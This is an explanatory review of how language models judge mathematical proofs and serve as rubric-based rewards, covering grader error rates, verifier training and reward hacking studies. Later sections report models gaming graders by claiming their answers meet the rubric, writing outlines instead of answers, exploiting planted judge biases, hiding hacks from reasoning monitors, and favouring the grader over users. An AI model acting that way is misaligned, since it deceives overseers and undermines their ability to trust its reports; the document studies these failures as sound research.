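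Accuracy alone also doesn't determine α and β. GPT-5's single verdicts differed from the label on 10.7% of the proofs. If all of these were invalid proofs that GPT-5 accepted, α would be 1 and β would be 0.17. If all were valid proofs that it rejected, α would be 0.70 and β would be 0.

The difference matters most when valid proofs are rare. With α = 1 and β = 0.17, 23% of the accepted proofs in this test would be invalid. On problems where only 5% of a model's attempts are valid, about three quarters of the proofs accepted by the same judge would be invalid. The text of an incorrect proof seldom reveals that the model failed. Of more than 1,700 incorrect proofs that Dekoninck and colleagues analysed, only 114 contained a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem.

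Of four models that both wrote and judged proofs, three were least accurate when judging their own. OpenAI's o3 correctly judged 77% of its own proofs and 85–88% of the others'. A model that misses an error while writing a proof may well miss it again while judging.

### Wrong acceptances at university level

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) counted the two errors separately. Its 48 experts, who had doctoral-level training, spent more than 1,000 hours marking over 1,300 proofs by five models. The 272 problems were at late undergraduate and early graduate level. Two experts marked each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1, which allowed a small oversight but no logical error. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs.

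Seven AI judges then marked the same proofs. The table takes β from the study and works out α from the share of all proofs that each judge passed, which must equal 0.677α + 0.323β:

| Judge | α | β | Verdicts matching the experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.91 | 0.38 | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.98 | 0.75 | 74% |
| Accepting every proof | 1 | 1 | 68% |

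Llama 4 Maverick judged 74% of the proofs correctly but accepted three quarters of the invalid ones. Its accuracy was that high only because two thirds of the proofs were valid.

GPT-5.2 Pro's β of 0.38 doesn't mean it missed 38% of fatal errors, because the failed proofs include those that scored 0.75, the mark for one small, isolated mistake. A judge that gave such a proof 0.9 was counted as wrongly accepting it. Grading mistakes by the experts can also inflate β. If these experts erred as often as the individual markers in the Open Proof Corpus, about a tenth of the proofs they failed would actually be valid.

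These details help reconcile the result with the Open Proof Corpus, where GPT-5's β could not have exceeded 0.17. The instructions also differed. Dekoninck and colleagues put considerable effort into their judging prompts, while Gonzalez and colleagues told each judge to return only a score and asked for the reasons in a second message. A judge that writes no analysis before its score is less likely to find the fault, although reasoning models such as GPT-5.2 Pro can work through a proof before they answer. The studies differ in too many ways to show which factor matters most.

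β can also be very low, as it was for Mang and colleagues' Gemini judge (0.03), but a small model had written those solutions and its errors may have been easier to spot.

The same judge can be lenient in one field and harsh in another. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs an average of 0.36 higher than the experts did, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Max scored them 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and xAI's Grok 4 scored them about 0.15 lower than the experts did. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts in that field accept standard steps without a written derivation, while the AI judges penalize proofs that omit it. These errors would partly cancel in an average across fields.

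Presentation explains a little of the judges' leniency. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick tended to favour proofs with denser mathematical typesetting, though the correlations were only about 0.16. GPT-5.2 Pro did not. Gonzalez and colleagues also found that judges hardly favoured proofs by models from their own family.

They also tried a stricter rubric, which penalised the use of advanced theorems without derivation. GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.67, and they concluded that more detailed instructions do little to improve a judge. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because the experts had used only the original rubric, so a judge that applied the stricter one should have agreed with them less. The small fall in average marks is better evidence that judges largely didn't apply the new rule. The average for Gemini 3 Pro's proofs, for example,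 fell only from 0.957 to 0.926. Both rubrics were written for the individual problem, so the comparison can't show how a judge would do without a rubric.

### What a reference solution and a marking scheme add

*ProofBench*, the data set that Ma and colleagues built for *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, does allow that comparison. It contains 435 solutions to 145 competition problems, written by three models and scored from 0 to 7 by five experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a marking scheme for each problem, which the experts used as a guide, but they also gave credit for valid alternative methods. For the 41% of solutions scored by more than one expert, the scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

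Ma and colleagues then had o3 score the solutions with different documents in front of it:

| What o3 received besides the problem and solution | Average error (points) | Within 1 point of the experts | Average score minus experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.68 | 50% | +0.92 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 65% | +0.48 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 73% | −0.38 |
| Both | 0.96 | 77% | −0.01 |
| Both, median of five runs | 0.93 | 78% | +0.01 |

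The marking scheme helped more than the reference solution, and using both helped only slightly more. The gap between the marking scheme and the reference solution was larger for weaker judges. For example, DeepSeek-R1's average error fell from 2.84 points to 2.74 with a reference solution and to 1.30 with a marking scheme.

Without either document, o3 scored weak proofs about 1.7 points too high and strong proofs 0.8 points lower than it did with both. Its scores therefore differed much less between good and bad proofs. In training, this would shrink the gap in average reward that favours valid proofs over invalid ones.

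Giving judges a reference solution had little effect in the Open Proof Corpus. Their accuracy changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 percentage points, and GPT-5's did not improve. This may be because a judge can sometimes find a false step without knowing the right solution. Partial-credit grading is different, because a judge has to know how much of the solution is missing to decide whether a failed attempt deserves 1 point or 4.

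Part of the marking scheme's benefit comes from giving the judge the same scheme that the experts used. When Ma and colleagues substituted a newly generated scheme, o3 agreed less with the experts. The new scheme may have been worse, which would make o3 worse at finding faults, or it may only have divided the points differently, which would lower agreement without affecting how well o3 finds faults.

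In October 2026, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues published a set of 48 solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which they made by planting errors in correct solutions (*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, 2026). A judge that relies on style would struggle to detect these errors, because much of the text comes from a good proof. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for identical marks and 0 for chance agreement, and penalises each disagreement in proportion to the square of its size.

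Agreement between two experts was 0.76. The AI judges stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them. Some small models, including GPT-5-mini, did worse with these documents because they failed to follow the reference solution and invented content. The judges named in the study, such as Gemini 3 Pro, are older than models like GPT-6 Astra, so its figures may understate what the best current judges can do.

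A judge with the right documents doesn't always need to be a strong model. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave three cheap models a correct proof and a rubric for each problem. On 200 proofs, two of the three were not statistically worse than Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at predicting whether human graders would pass a proof. On the full set of 1,000 proofs, a majority vote of the three gave α = 0.91. Even when all three had to accept a proof, human graders had failed about one in seven of the accepted proofs.

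### Choosing the best of several proofs

Developers also use judges to pick one proof from many. A pass-or-fail judge is poorly suited to this because it can't rank the proofs it accepts, so a flawed proof it accepts is as likely to be chosen as a perfect one. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. A pass-or-fail judge chose proofs that experts scored at 2.48 out of 7 on average. The best grader, which used both documents and five runs, chose proofs that averaged 4.14. Always choosing the best proof would have averaged 4.62.

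The studies disagree about whether comparing proofs directly works better than judging them one at a time. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini choose among its own proofs, of which 26% were valid. Judging them one at a time raised the share of valid choices to 36%, and a tournament of pairwise comparisons raised it to 47%. Ma and colleagues found that their grader, which had a marking scheme, beat tournaments. Without a marking scheme, o4-mini had to set its own standard for each proof, and a comparison at least applies the same standard to both proofs in a pair.

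### One overall judge or several specialised ones

Another approach is to give each judge less to look for. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, used problems that ask for the best constant in an inequality or for the relation between two expressions. At first one model judged the whole solution, both answer and reasoning, and it agreed poorly with human labels on 80 solutions. They replaced it with a judge for the final answer and four that each look for one kind of fault:

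| Judge | Fault it looks for | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Toy case | Concluding that an inequality always holds because it holds for a = 1, b = 2, c = 3 | 91% |
| Logical gap | Stating a bound without deriving it | 96% |
| Approximation | Replacing √2 with 1.414 in a step that needs the exact value | 96% |
| Calculation | Arithmetic slips | 71% |

A solution passes only if all five judges accept it. The results are encouraging for detecting logical gaps, the fault that matters most in an argument like The Gap. The calculation judge did worst even though it runs the arithmetic as a computer program, presumably because a language model first has to extract the right expressions from the text.

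The comparison with the single judge is less clear than the table suggests, because Sheng and colleagues checked each specialised judge against labels for its own fault but checked the single judge on the overall verdict. If the four step judges' errors were independent, all four would be right about the same solution only 60% of the time. Many of the other overall verdicts could still be right, since a solution with two faults fails even if one judge misses its fault. But the judges would miss an error of a kind that none of them looks for.

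The combined judges were strict. Grok 3 mini gave the right final answer to 71.5% of the test problems, but only 6% of its solutions also passed all four step judges. The judges may have wrongly rejected some valid solutions.

### How invalid proofs get through

A judge can check that every statement in a proof is true without noticing that the statements don't prove the conclusion. One QEDBench problem illustrates this. A network has n points, and any half of them together have at least n/2 + cn neighbours, where c is a positive constant. Each of k sets of points, W₁ to Wₖ, contains at least (1 − c)n of the points. The task is to prove that some route visits a point in W₁, then one in W₂, and so on, always moving between neighbours.

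It is true that some point in W₁ has a neighbour in W₂, that some point in W₂ has a neighbour in W₃, and so on to the end. A solver might conclude that the route exists. But the link into W₂ may arrive at a different point from the one where the link to W₃ begins, so the links need not join up. A valid proof keeps track of all the points that a route can reach. If a route can reach at least n/2 points at one stage, then the number it can reach in the next set is at least

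(n/2 + cn) + (1 − c)n − n = n/2

so the route never gets stuck. The invalid version has true statements and a true conclusion, and one of the problem's two rubrics gives it half marks. The Gap has the same defect. To catch it, a judge has to look for the missing warrant, as Weber's mathematicians did.

Errors in definitions are harder to see because they may change only a word. One proof in QEDBench had to cover arbitrary networks but assumed a finite one so that its induction would end. Another left out the requirement that a network be connected. A reader who didn't compare the proofs' assumptions with those of the problems could miss both errors.

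Nader, Aljabea and colleagues (2026), in *GTBench*, found signs of this weakness in graph theory, the mathematics of such networks. Five models each attempted 11 graduate-level proofs, once with a plain question and once with an instruction to reason step by step. Three experienced mathematics teachers and GPT-4o judged the results, with a reference proof to hand. On the plain-question proofs, the experts' average kappa with each other was 0.68, and GPT-4o's with the experts was 0.50. (This is the unweighted version, for correct-or-incorrect verdicts.)

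In one problem, two experts found that four models had invented or misstated a theorem, but GPT-4o, the judge, classified the error as a wrong choice of method. Nader and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4o is poor at identifying subtle errors of definition. It still rejected those proofs, even though it misidentified the error.

GPT-4o's wrong acceptances seem to have come from short, plausible proofs. It accepted 3 of the 11 proofs by Mistral Large 3 (27%), whereas the experts accepted 12% on average, and it accepted one by Llama 3.3 that every expert rejected. It was too strict with very long answers. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reasoned step by step, its answers averaged 7,611 words, and GPT-4o rejected them all, while the experts accepted 18%. With 11 problems, one proof changes a model's score by 9 percentage points, and GPT-4o was an old judge by 2026, so these results are more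 useful as examples of possible failures than as measurements of current judges.

A judge may also find a fault and then give the wrong score. Ma and colleagues read 50 solutions where their grader's score differed from the experts' by at least 2 points in two of its five runs. The grader often treated a fatal error, such as a broken reduction to a simpler case, as a minor lack of justification. It also rewarded solutions that resembled the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, even when their central claims were false.

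How a judge labels a fault matters because penalties in marking schemes vary widely. In the scheme for one olympiad problem, a proof with a minor gap loses 1 point, one with a flawed lemma can get at most 5, and one that stops after an early counting argument can get at most 3. A judge that quotes the faulty line but labels the fault minor can therefore give twice the deserved mark. The grader was about as likely to mark too low as too high, sometimes because it deducted points twice for one flaw or deducted them for missing trivial justifications.

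Some judges mark solutions too generously even when they have a marking scheme and a reference solution. Given both, Gemini 3 Pro marked Ospanov and colleagues' solutions 1.38 points too high on average and Kimi K2.5 marked them 2.15 points too high, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash marked them 0.62 points too low. Ospanov and colleagues then had each model write a justification for every mark from 0 to 7 and rate how fair each one was, checking the most promising marks more often. This cut Gemini 3 Pro's excess to 0.34 points and raised its weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, from 0.45 to 0.63.

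### Judging without an answer key

Experts can usually settle a dispute about a proof by pointing to the false step, but they have no such way to settle which of two research ideas is better, at least until someone has tried both. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI judges on choices between research ideas. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

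The researchers agreed on 53% of preferences before discussion, and afterwards on 68% of those they held with strong confidence. Discussion helped partly because some disagreements came from one person misreading a proposal. Others were differences of opinion about whether a technique would work. Baig and colleagues kept only confident preferences with a gap of at least two points, which left 92 pairs and raised estimated agreement to 77%. The test therefore contains the clearer choices, and people would agree less often about a typical pair.

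Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, so doing well on other tasks doesn't guarantee good judgement on this one.

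Fable 5 chose correctly on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but on only about 4 of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, on such pairs, models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers its question, even though a proposal that does this well can still be a poor use of a researcher's time.

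## What happens when a rubric or an AI proof grader becomes the reward?

Most measurements of an AI judge's errors use proofs by models that never trained against that judge. When the judge's score becomes the reward, the model learns to write whatever the judge passes, so a fault the judge misses may become common even if it was rare before training. Two projects from 2025 nevertheless report that this kind of training improved reasoning.

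### A rubric as the reward

Mang and colleagues found that 38% of their answer-trained model's right answers rested on invalid reasoning. They also trained a model on a rubric-based reward, which they built in three stages. Gemini 2.5 Pro first wrote a ten-point rubric for each problem, with criteria that any valid method could meet and that targeted the known kinds of false positive. The prompt banned vague terms such as "rigor" and included a worked example about proving that a quadrilateral is a square, where a solver who shows only that the four sides are equal can't get full points because the shape could be a rhombus. The researchers discarded problems that Gemini answered wrongly.

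Gemini then used the rubrics to score a large set of solutions from 0 to 10. People reviewed 1,320 of these scores and disagreed with only 19. Finally, the researchers trained a small model to predict Gemini's scores, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, with this reward:

1 − |predicted score − Gemini's score| / 10

The resulting judge was useful but imperfect. False positives made up 98.2% of the solutions it scored 0 and 17.6% of those it scored 10.

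Mang and colleagues trained two copies of the same 4-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on about 9,000 problems. One copy earned 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and the other earned the rubric score. They gave each model 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. The answer-trained model solved 26.7% of the problems (8) with reasoning that passed a check, and the rubric-trained model solved 62.6% (about 19). Miracle steps, where the right result appears without a derivation, fell from 175 cases to 50.

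Gemini checked the final solutions and also provided the scores used to train the reward model, so the check wasn't independent of the reward. If Gemini tends to miss some kind of fault, the reward model could have learned to miss it too, and the final check could then have missed it in the trained model's solutions. Repeated attempts make this worse, because a judge that accepts only 1 in 153 invalid solutions still has about an even chance of accepting at least one out of 100 invalid ones.

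Human annotators tested for such a bias by reading right-answer solutions from both models, which had each written four solutions per question:

| | Answer-trained model | Rubric-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Right-answer solutions | 403 | 457 |
| Valid, according to the annotators | 251 | 304 |
| Invalid, according to the annotators | 152 (38%) | 153 (33%) |
| Invalid solutions that Gemini accepted | 8 | 1 |

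Gemini did not grade the rubric-trained model more leniently, so favouritism probably doesn't explain the AIME result. But the annotators' labels suggest a smaller benefit than the headline figures do. The rubric-trained model wrote 53 more valid solutions and just as many invalid ones, and the fall in the invalid share from 38% to 33% could be due to chance.

The errors in invalid solutions may have become less serious. In Gemini's classification, errors that don't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, while unchecked preconditions fell from 232 to 113. On the earlier puzzle about repeated reflections, the rubric-trained model correctly showed that two rounds return the point to where it started. It then wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3) in an unnecessary check at the end, so the solution counted as a false positive.

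In measuring the 71% fall, Mang and colleagues left out solutions to which Gemini had given full rubric marks, because the reward could not discourage them. If training had taught the model to write miracle steps that earn full marks, the count would have missed those steps. They also lacked the resources to compare the rubrics with direct scoring by Gemini, so the gain may come from using a strong model as the judge rather than from the rubrics.

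### A grader that must find real faults

Mang and colleagues kept their reward model fixed during training. *DeepSeekMath-V2* describes a system in which the judge and the proof-writing model improve in turn.

The developers collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, had a model attempt them, and had mathematicians score a sample of the attempts. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, one with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and one with a fatal flaw got 0. The developers then trained a verifier to list each proof's faults and give a score. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematician's.

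Under this reward, a verifier that correctly gives a bad proof 0 gets full reward even if every fault it lists is imaginary. The developers therefore had experts score the verifier's reports, and trained a second verifier to judge whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. They multiplied the first verifier's reward by the second's rating, so inventing a fault now lowered its reward. The average rating of its reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. Because the second verifier supplied those ratings, they aren't independent evidence of the improvement.

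The last component is the generator, which writes a proof and then assesses it in the same format as the verifier. In simplified form, its reward is:

0.76 × (verifier's score) + 0.24 × (1 − |generator's own score − verifier's score|) × (quality of the self-assessment)

If the quality of the self-assessment is 1 whenever the scores match, the main cases are:

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
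|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | at most 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A failed proof now gets a higher reward if the generator admits the failure. Suppose the generator makes 16 invalid attempts, correctly reports the faults in 4, and presents the other 12 as complete, and the verifier catches every fault. Under GRPO, the algorithm used here, the 4 attempts with reported faults get an advantage of +1.73 and the other 12 get −0.58. This reverses the earlier example of credit for effort, where nonsense got a higher reward than an admission of failure.

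The incentive to admit a fault in a proof depends on how often the verifier catches it. Suppose the verifier passes a particular invalid proof with probability q. Claiming that the proof is complete then earns q on average, while admitting the fault earns 0.76q + 0.24(1 − q). The two are equal at q = 0.5, so admitting the fault earns more only if the verifier catches it more than half the time.

DeepSeek's developers tried to keep the verifier able to judge the generator's proofs by retraining it on the newest ones. They ran the verifier many times on each proof and used further runs to check the faults it reported. If enough reports agreed on a real fault, the proof received the lowest score any run had given it. If no run found a real fault, it received 1. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and the developers report that its labels agreed well with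 experts' judgments.

Checking a proof repeatedly helps when the verifier detects a fault only occasionally. With a 10% chance of detecting it each time, 64 independent readings would all miss it about once in 850 cases. But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of fault, more readings won't help. The procedure would label the faulty proof as perfect, and retraining on that label would train the verifier to accept others like it.

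The best evidence that this didn't ruin the system comes from its competition proofs, which mathematicians marked. It fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. These results required a large search, with up to 16 rounds of revision and 64 verifications of each proof. Each fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 verifications. On most of the problems it didn't fully solve, the generator identified real faults in its own work.

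This is stronger evidence of valid reasoning than the AIME result, because the people who marked the proofs had no part in the reward. But DeepSeek didn't train a comparable model without the second verifier or the reward for self-assessment, so we can't tell from the scores how much either contributed.

### Criteria credited but not met

Rubric rewards have a worse record on open-ended questions, where researchers have looked hardest for reward hacking. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. Each question had its own list of weighted criteria, and a judge checked whether the answer met each one. They trained the model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.

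Three leading models from different companies then judged the same answers by the same criteria. Only the judge had changed, so any difference in reward came from the judges and not from the rubric. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three reference judges rejected:

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
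|---|---|---|
| All criteria wrongly credited before training, medicine | 10% | 5% |
| All criteria wrongly credited before training, science | 20% | 6% |
| New credits rejected during training, medicine | 39% rising to 65% | 15–21%, no trend |
| New credits rejected during training, science | 63% rising to 75% | 19–28%, no trend |

The first two rows count errors among all criteria and the last two count them only among new credits, so the figures aren't directly comparable. They still show that a judge's ordinary error rate is a poor guide to what a model will learn from it. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited one medical criterion in ten before training, but by the end of training most of the new credits it gave were wrong.

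The damage also appeared on HealthBench, a separate test of medical answers with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge improved until step 200 but had lost a quarter of that gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in much the same way as the smaller one.

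Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the judge wrongly gave credit in each of 53,447 cases, and grouped the descriptions. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In 35%, the judge treated something unstated as present, often by inferring a claim the answer never made. In the other 29%, the judge accepted something related but different, such as text on the right topic. The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, but in nearly the same proportions.

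A judge that makes the second kind of error is like a generous reader of The Gap, who supplies the fact about primes that the student never mentioned. If a rubric for that theorem had the criterion "justifies why 3 divides n", the judge might infer the justification and award the point. The model would then get the same reward whether or not it wrote the justification. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test proofs, so how often this would happen is unknown.

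### What the rubric leaves out

A perfectly accurate judge can still reward a bad answer if the rubric doesn't mention what is wrong with it. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and gets full marks because the rubric checks only the capital. Their remedy, applied before training, is to have one model write bad answers that satisfy the rubric and another revise the rubric to catch them.

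Mahmoud and colleagues found this problem even with their strong judge. They had the three reference models compare medical answers from before and after training. With the rubric, the reference models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, but without it they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

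The structure of the rubrics may explain this. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that required the judge to check whether a claim was true or to penalise something unwanted. Training raised the share of presence criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of truth and penalty criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also became much longer and contained more false claims.

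These are correlations, and the judges who worked without a rubric may have disliked long answers. The experiments on fluent arguments also showed that an overall impression is a poor way to judge validity. But the loss of factual correctness is hard to explain by taste, and all three judges agreed on the direction of the changes.

With the strong judge instead of the weak one, overall quality fell by 0.95 points rather than 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 rather than 1.65 in science. Even in the best case, science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric.

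Rubrics for proofs probably have the same imbalance. A rubric writer can list the steps a proof needs, but not every false statement a model might put between them. A model could then earn most of the points by including the expected steps, whether or not they follow from one another. Mang and colleagues tried to prevent this by including criteria for the links between steps. That may be one reason their results were better, though mathematics also differs from medical advice in many other ways.

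### Biases planted on purpose

In ordinary training, a judge has many biases at once and nobody knows an answer's true quality, so it is hard to tell what caused a particular failure. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known bias to the reward. One judge scored each answer against the rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had one particular irrelevant feature. The model received only the total, but the researchers could track the two parts separately.

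They tested four features on two kinds of task, instruction-following and health questions. They dated the start of reward hacking to the step at which the bonus had clearly inflated the reward and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. The table also gives each model's score on a separate test of the same skill:

| Rewarded feature | Instructions: hacking began | Instructions: test score | Health: hacking began | Health: test score |
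|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | – | 31.7 | – | 42.8 |
| None | – | 33.3 | – | 47.4 |
| Particular words | step 116 | 27.3 | step 91 | 44.4 |
| Blessings | never | – | step 68 | 43.2 |
| A fixed format | step 301 | 27.3 | never | – |
| Self-praise | step 478 | 23.7 | step 460 | 36.1 |

Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that in the other two, the model produced the feature by chance so rarely that it had little opportunity to learn that the feature was rewarded.

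How soon hacking began depended on how often the feature accompanied good answers early in training. Blessings on health questions and particular words in the instruction task were slightly more common in successful answers than in failures, and hacking began within 116 steps. Self-praise was more common in failures and took more than 450 steps to spread. This agrees with Soubki and colleagues' account of hitchhiking traits. Six runs of one small model are too few to firmly establish the relationship, but repeating some of them with larger and smaller bonuses gave the same pattern.

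Self-praise also did the most damage. By the end of training, the models that learned it scored well below where they had started on both tests. The drop came late, after hundreds of steps without obvious trouble, so a developer who tested the reward for only 300 steps would have missed it. The experiment shows how a model responds to a judge's bias of this size, but not how often real judges have one.

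### Answers that claim to be correct

The same behaviour has appeared without any planted bias. In *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), researchers first trained a small model to imitate a larger one that had been shown the rubric and told to maximise the score. They then trained the small model with reinforcement learning, using rubric scores from Qwen3-32B as the reward. After 600 steps, a search for key phrases flagged 3,082 of 4,096 answers (75%) for claiming to be correct or to satisfy the rubric.

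For one question, a model had to derive a formula in statistical physics. It described its answer as factual, clearly labelled and at least 7,000 words long, and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The passage that the researchers quote contains none of the derivation, but the judge gave the answer full marks. A model trained by a different method wrote out explicit formulas for the same question and got 0.648.

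Wang, Shi and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers. They told it not to give credit for such claims alone and to quote the text that met each criterion. The average score of all 4,096 answers fell from 0.83 to 0.40. The other answers kept their original scores, so the flagged ones must have lost about 0.57 points each on average, more than half of their original average.

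Stricter grading in general, rather than the claims, may have caused some of that loss. The differently trained model's score barely fell (0.894 to 0.889), but the judge regraded only the 1.7% of its answers that the search had flagged. The comparison therefore can't show how much an honest answer would lose under the new instructions.

The original instructions probably made the judge easier to fool. The judge had to return a list of true-or-false verdicts without explanations, so it never had to identify the text that satisfied a criterion. The high scores also weakened the training signal. For 41% of the questions, all eight answers in a group got full marks, so the rubric score could not distinguish the better ones.

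The researchers suspected that the model had picked up such claims by imitating answers written to maximise a score. In another run, they asked the larger model simply to write a complete answer using the rubric. The small model then developed a different trick, writing instructions for an answer instead of the answer itself. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to provide an example and discuss the performance implications, and the judge gave it 30 out of 30. By step 896, a search for such outlines flagged 43% of answers, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.68 to 0.36.

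A model can do the same in a proof by writing "it is easy to verify that" or "the remaining cases are similar" in place of the reasoning. Mathematicians use these phrases legitimately when a reader can fill in the missing steps. A judge that gives credit for such a phrase without trying to fill in those steps would reward a model for using it at the hardest step.

### Learning what the grader wants

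One response to shortcuts is to penalise them wherever they appear, including in the model's private reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which such a penalty extended to the written reasoning. Terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

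If signs of hacking in the solutions fairly measure how many hacks there were, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run where the reward did not depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention hacks less often, although the run was small and not part of any released model.

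A proof grader could create the same incentive by deducting more for an admitted gap than for a hidden one. The model can then avoid the deduction meant for the gap by removing the admission. DeepSeek's generator had the opposite incentive because it received a higher reward for reporting a fault than for concealing it, provided the verifier was likely to find the fault.

The model in Google's run could have reached this result by trial and error, without knowing anything about its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), the study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether training also makes a model more inclined to do what it believes its grader wants. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which had included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing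 and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often.

This was a single run of one model, and the attempt to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3 failed. If the tendency is real, it would remove a limit that Wang, Hao and colleagues saw in their experiments, where a model could exploit a bias only after producing the rewarded feature by chance. A model that reasons about its grader could guess that the grader will accept a confident "clearly" in place of a proof, and try it deliberately.

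## Which judging protocols would catch an invalid argument?

A model in training adapts to its judge, so a judging protocol has to keep catching invalid arguments as the model finds new ways to write them. Researchers have tested some protocols on language models and others only on people, and a few are still proposals:

| Protocol | Problem it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Name the faulty step before scoring | Right verdicts for wrong reasons | Models |
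| State the warrant for each step | Steps that only look connected | Models, for right answers; people, for comprehension |
| Cap the score at a fatal gap | Good presentation outweighing a fatal fault | Proposal as a training reward; competitions use it |
| Second reading with a forced verdict | Hasty or undecided judging | People; a variant on models |
| Hide the author | Trust in a name | People; informal reports on models |
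| Include false theorems | Belief in the conclusion | Proposal |
| Plant known invalid proofs | Not knowing β | Models, in one-off tests; proposal during training |
| Require every repeated check to pass | Faults that a judge notices only sometimes | Models |
| Train the author against a weaker checker | Arguments that are hard to follow | Models and people, for right answers |
| Formal proof | Any step that doesn't follow | Models |
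| Check each part of a proof separately | Faults lost in a long text | Models |

### Naming the fault before giving the score

A judge that returns only a score can be right for the wrong reason, like the students who rejected the flawed argument about √n without finding its fault. If the judge must quote the faulty line and explain the error before giving a score, someone else can check the explanation.

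Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, measured how often AI judges pass such a check. Their test set, VerifierBench, contains 888 proofs that language models wrote for problems at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level. Experts marked the errors in each proof, and another model compared every judge's reasons with theirs:

| Judge | α | β | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reasons |
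|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 0.79 | 0.27 | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.78 | 0.29 | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 0.51 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 35% |

GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but gave wrong or incomplete reasons for about a quarter of those rejections. The β values are probably higher than they would be on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues favoured proofs on which another model's repeated checks had disagreed.

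Rewarding good reasons may also improve the verdicts. Kong and colleagues trained one copy of a smaller model to give the right verdict and another to match the experts' reasons as well. The copy trained on both rejected 72% of invalid proofs, while the copy trained only on verdicts rejected 67%. Both accepted about 66% of valid proofs. The test used only 94 proofs, so the difference could be due to chance.

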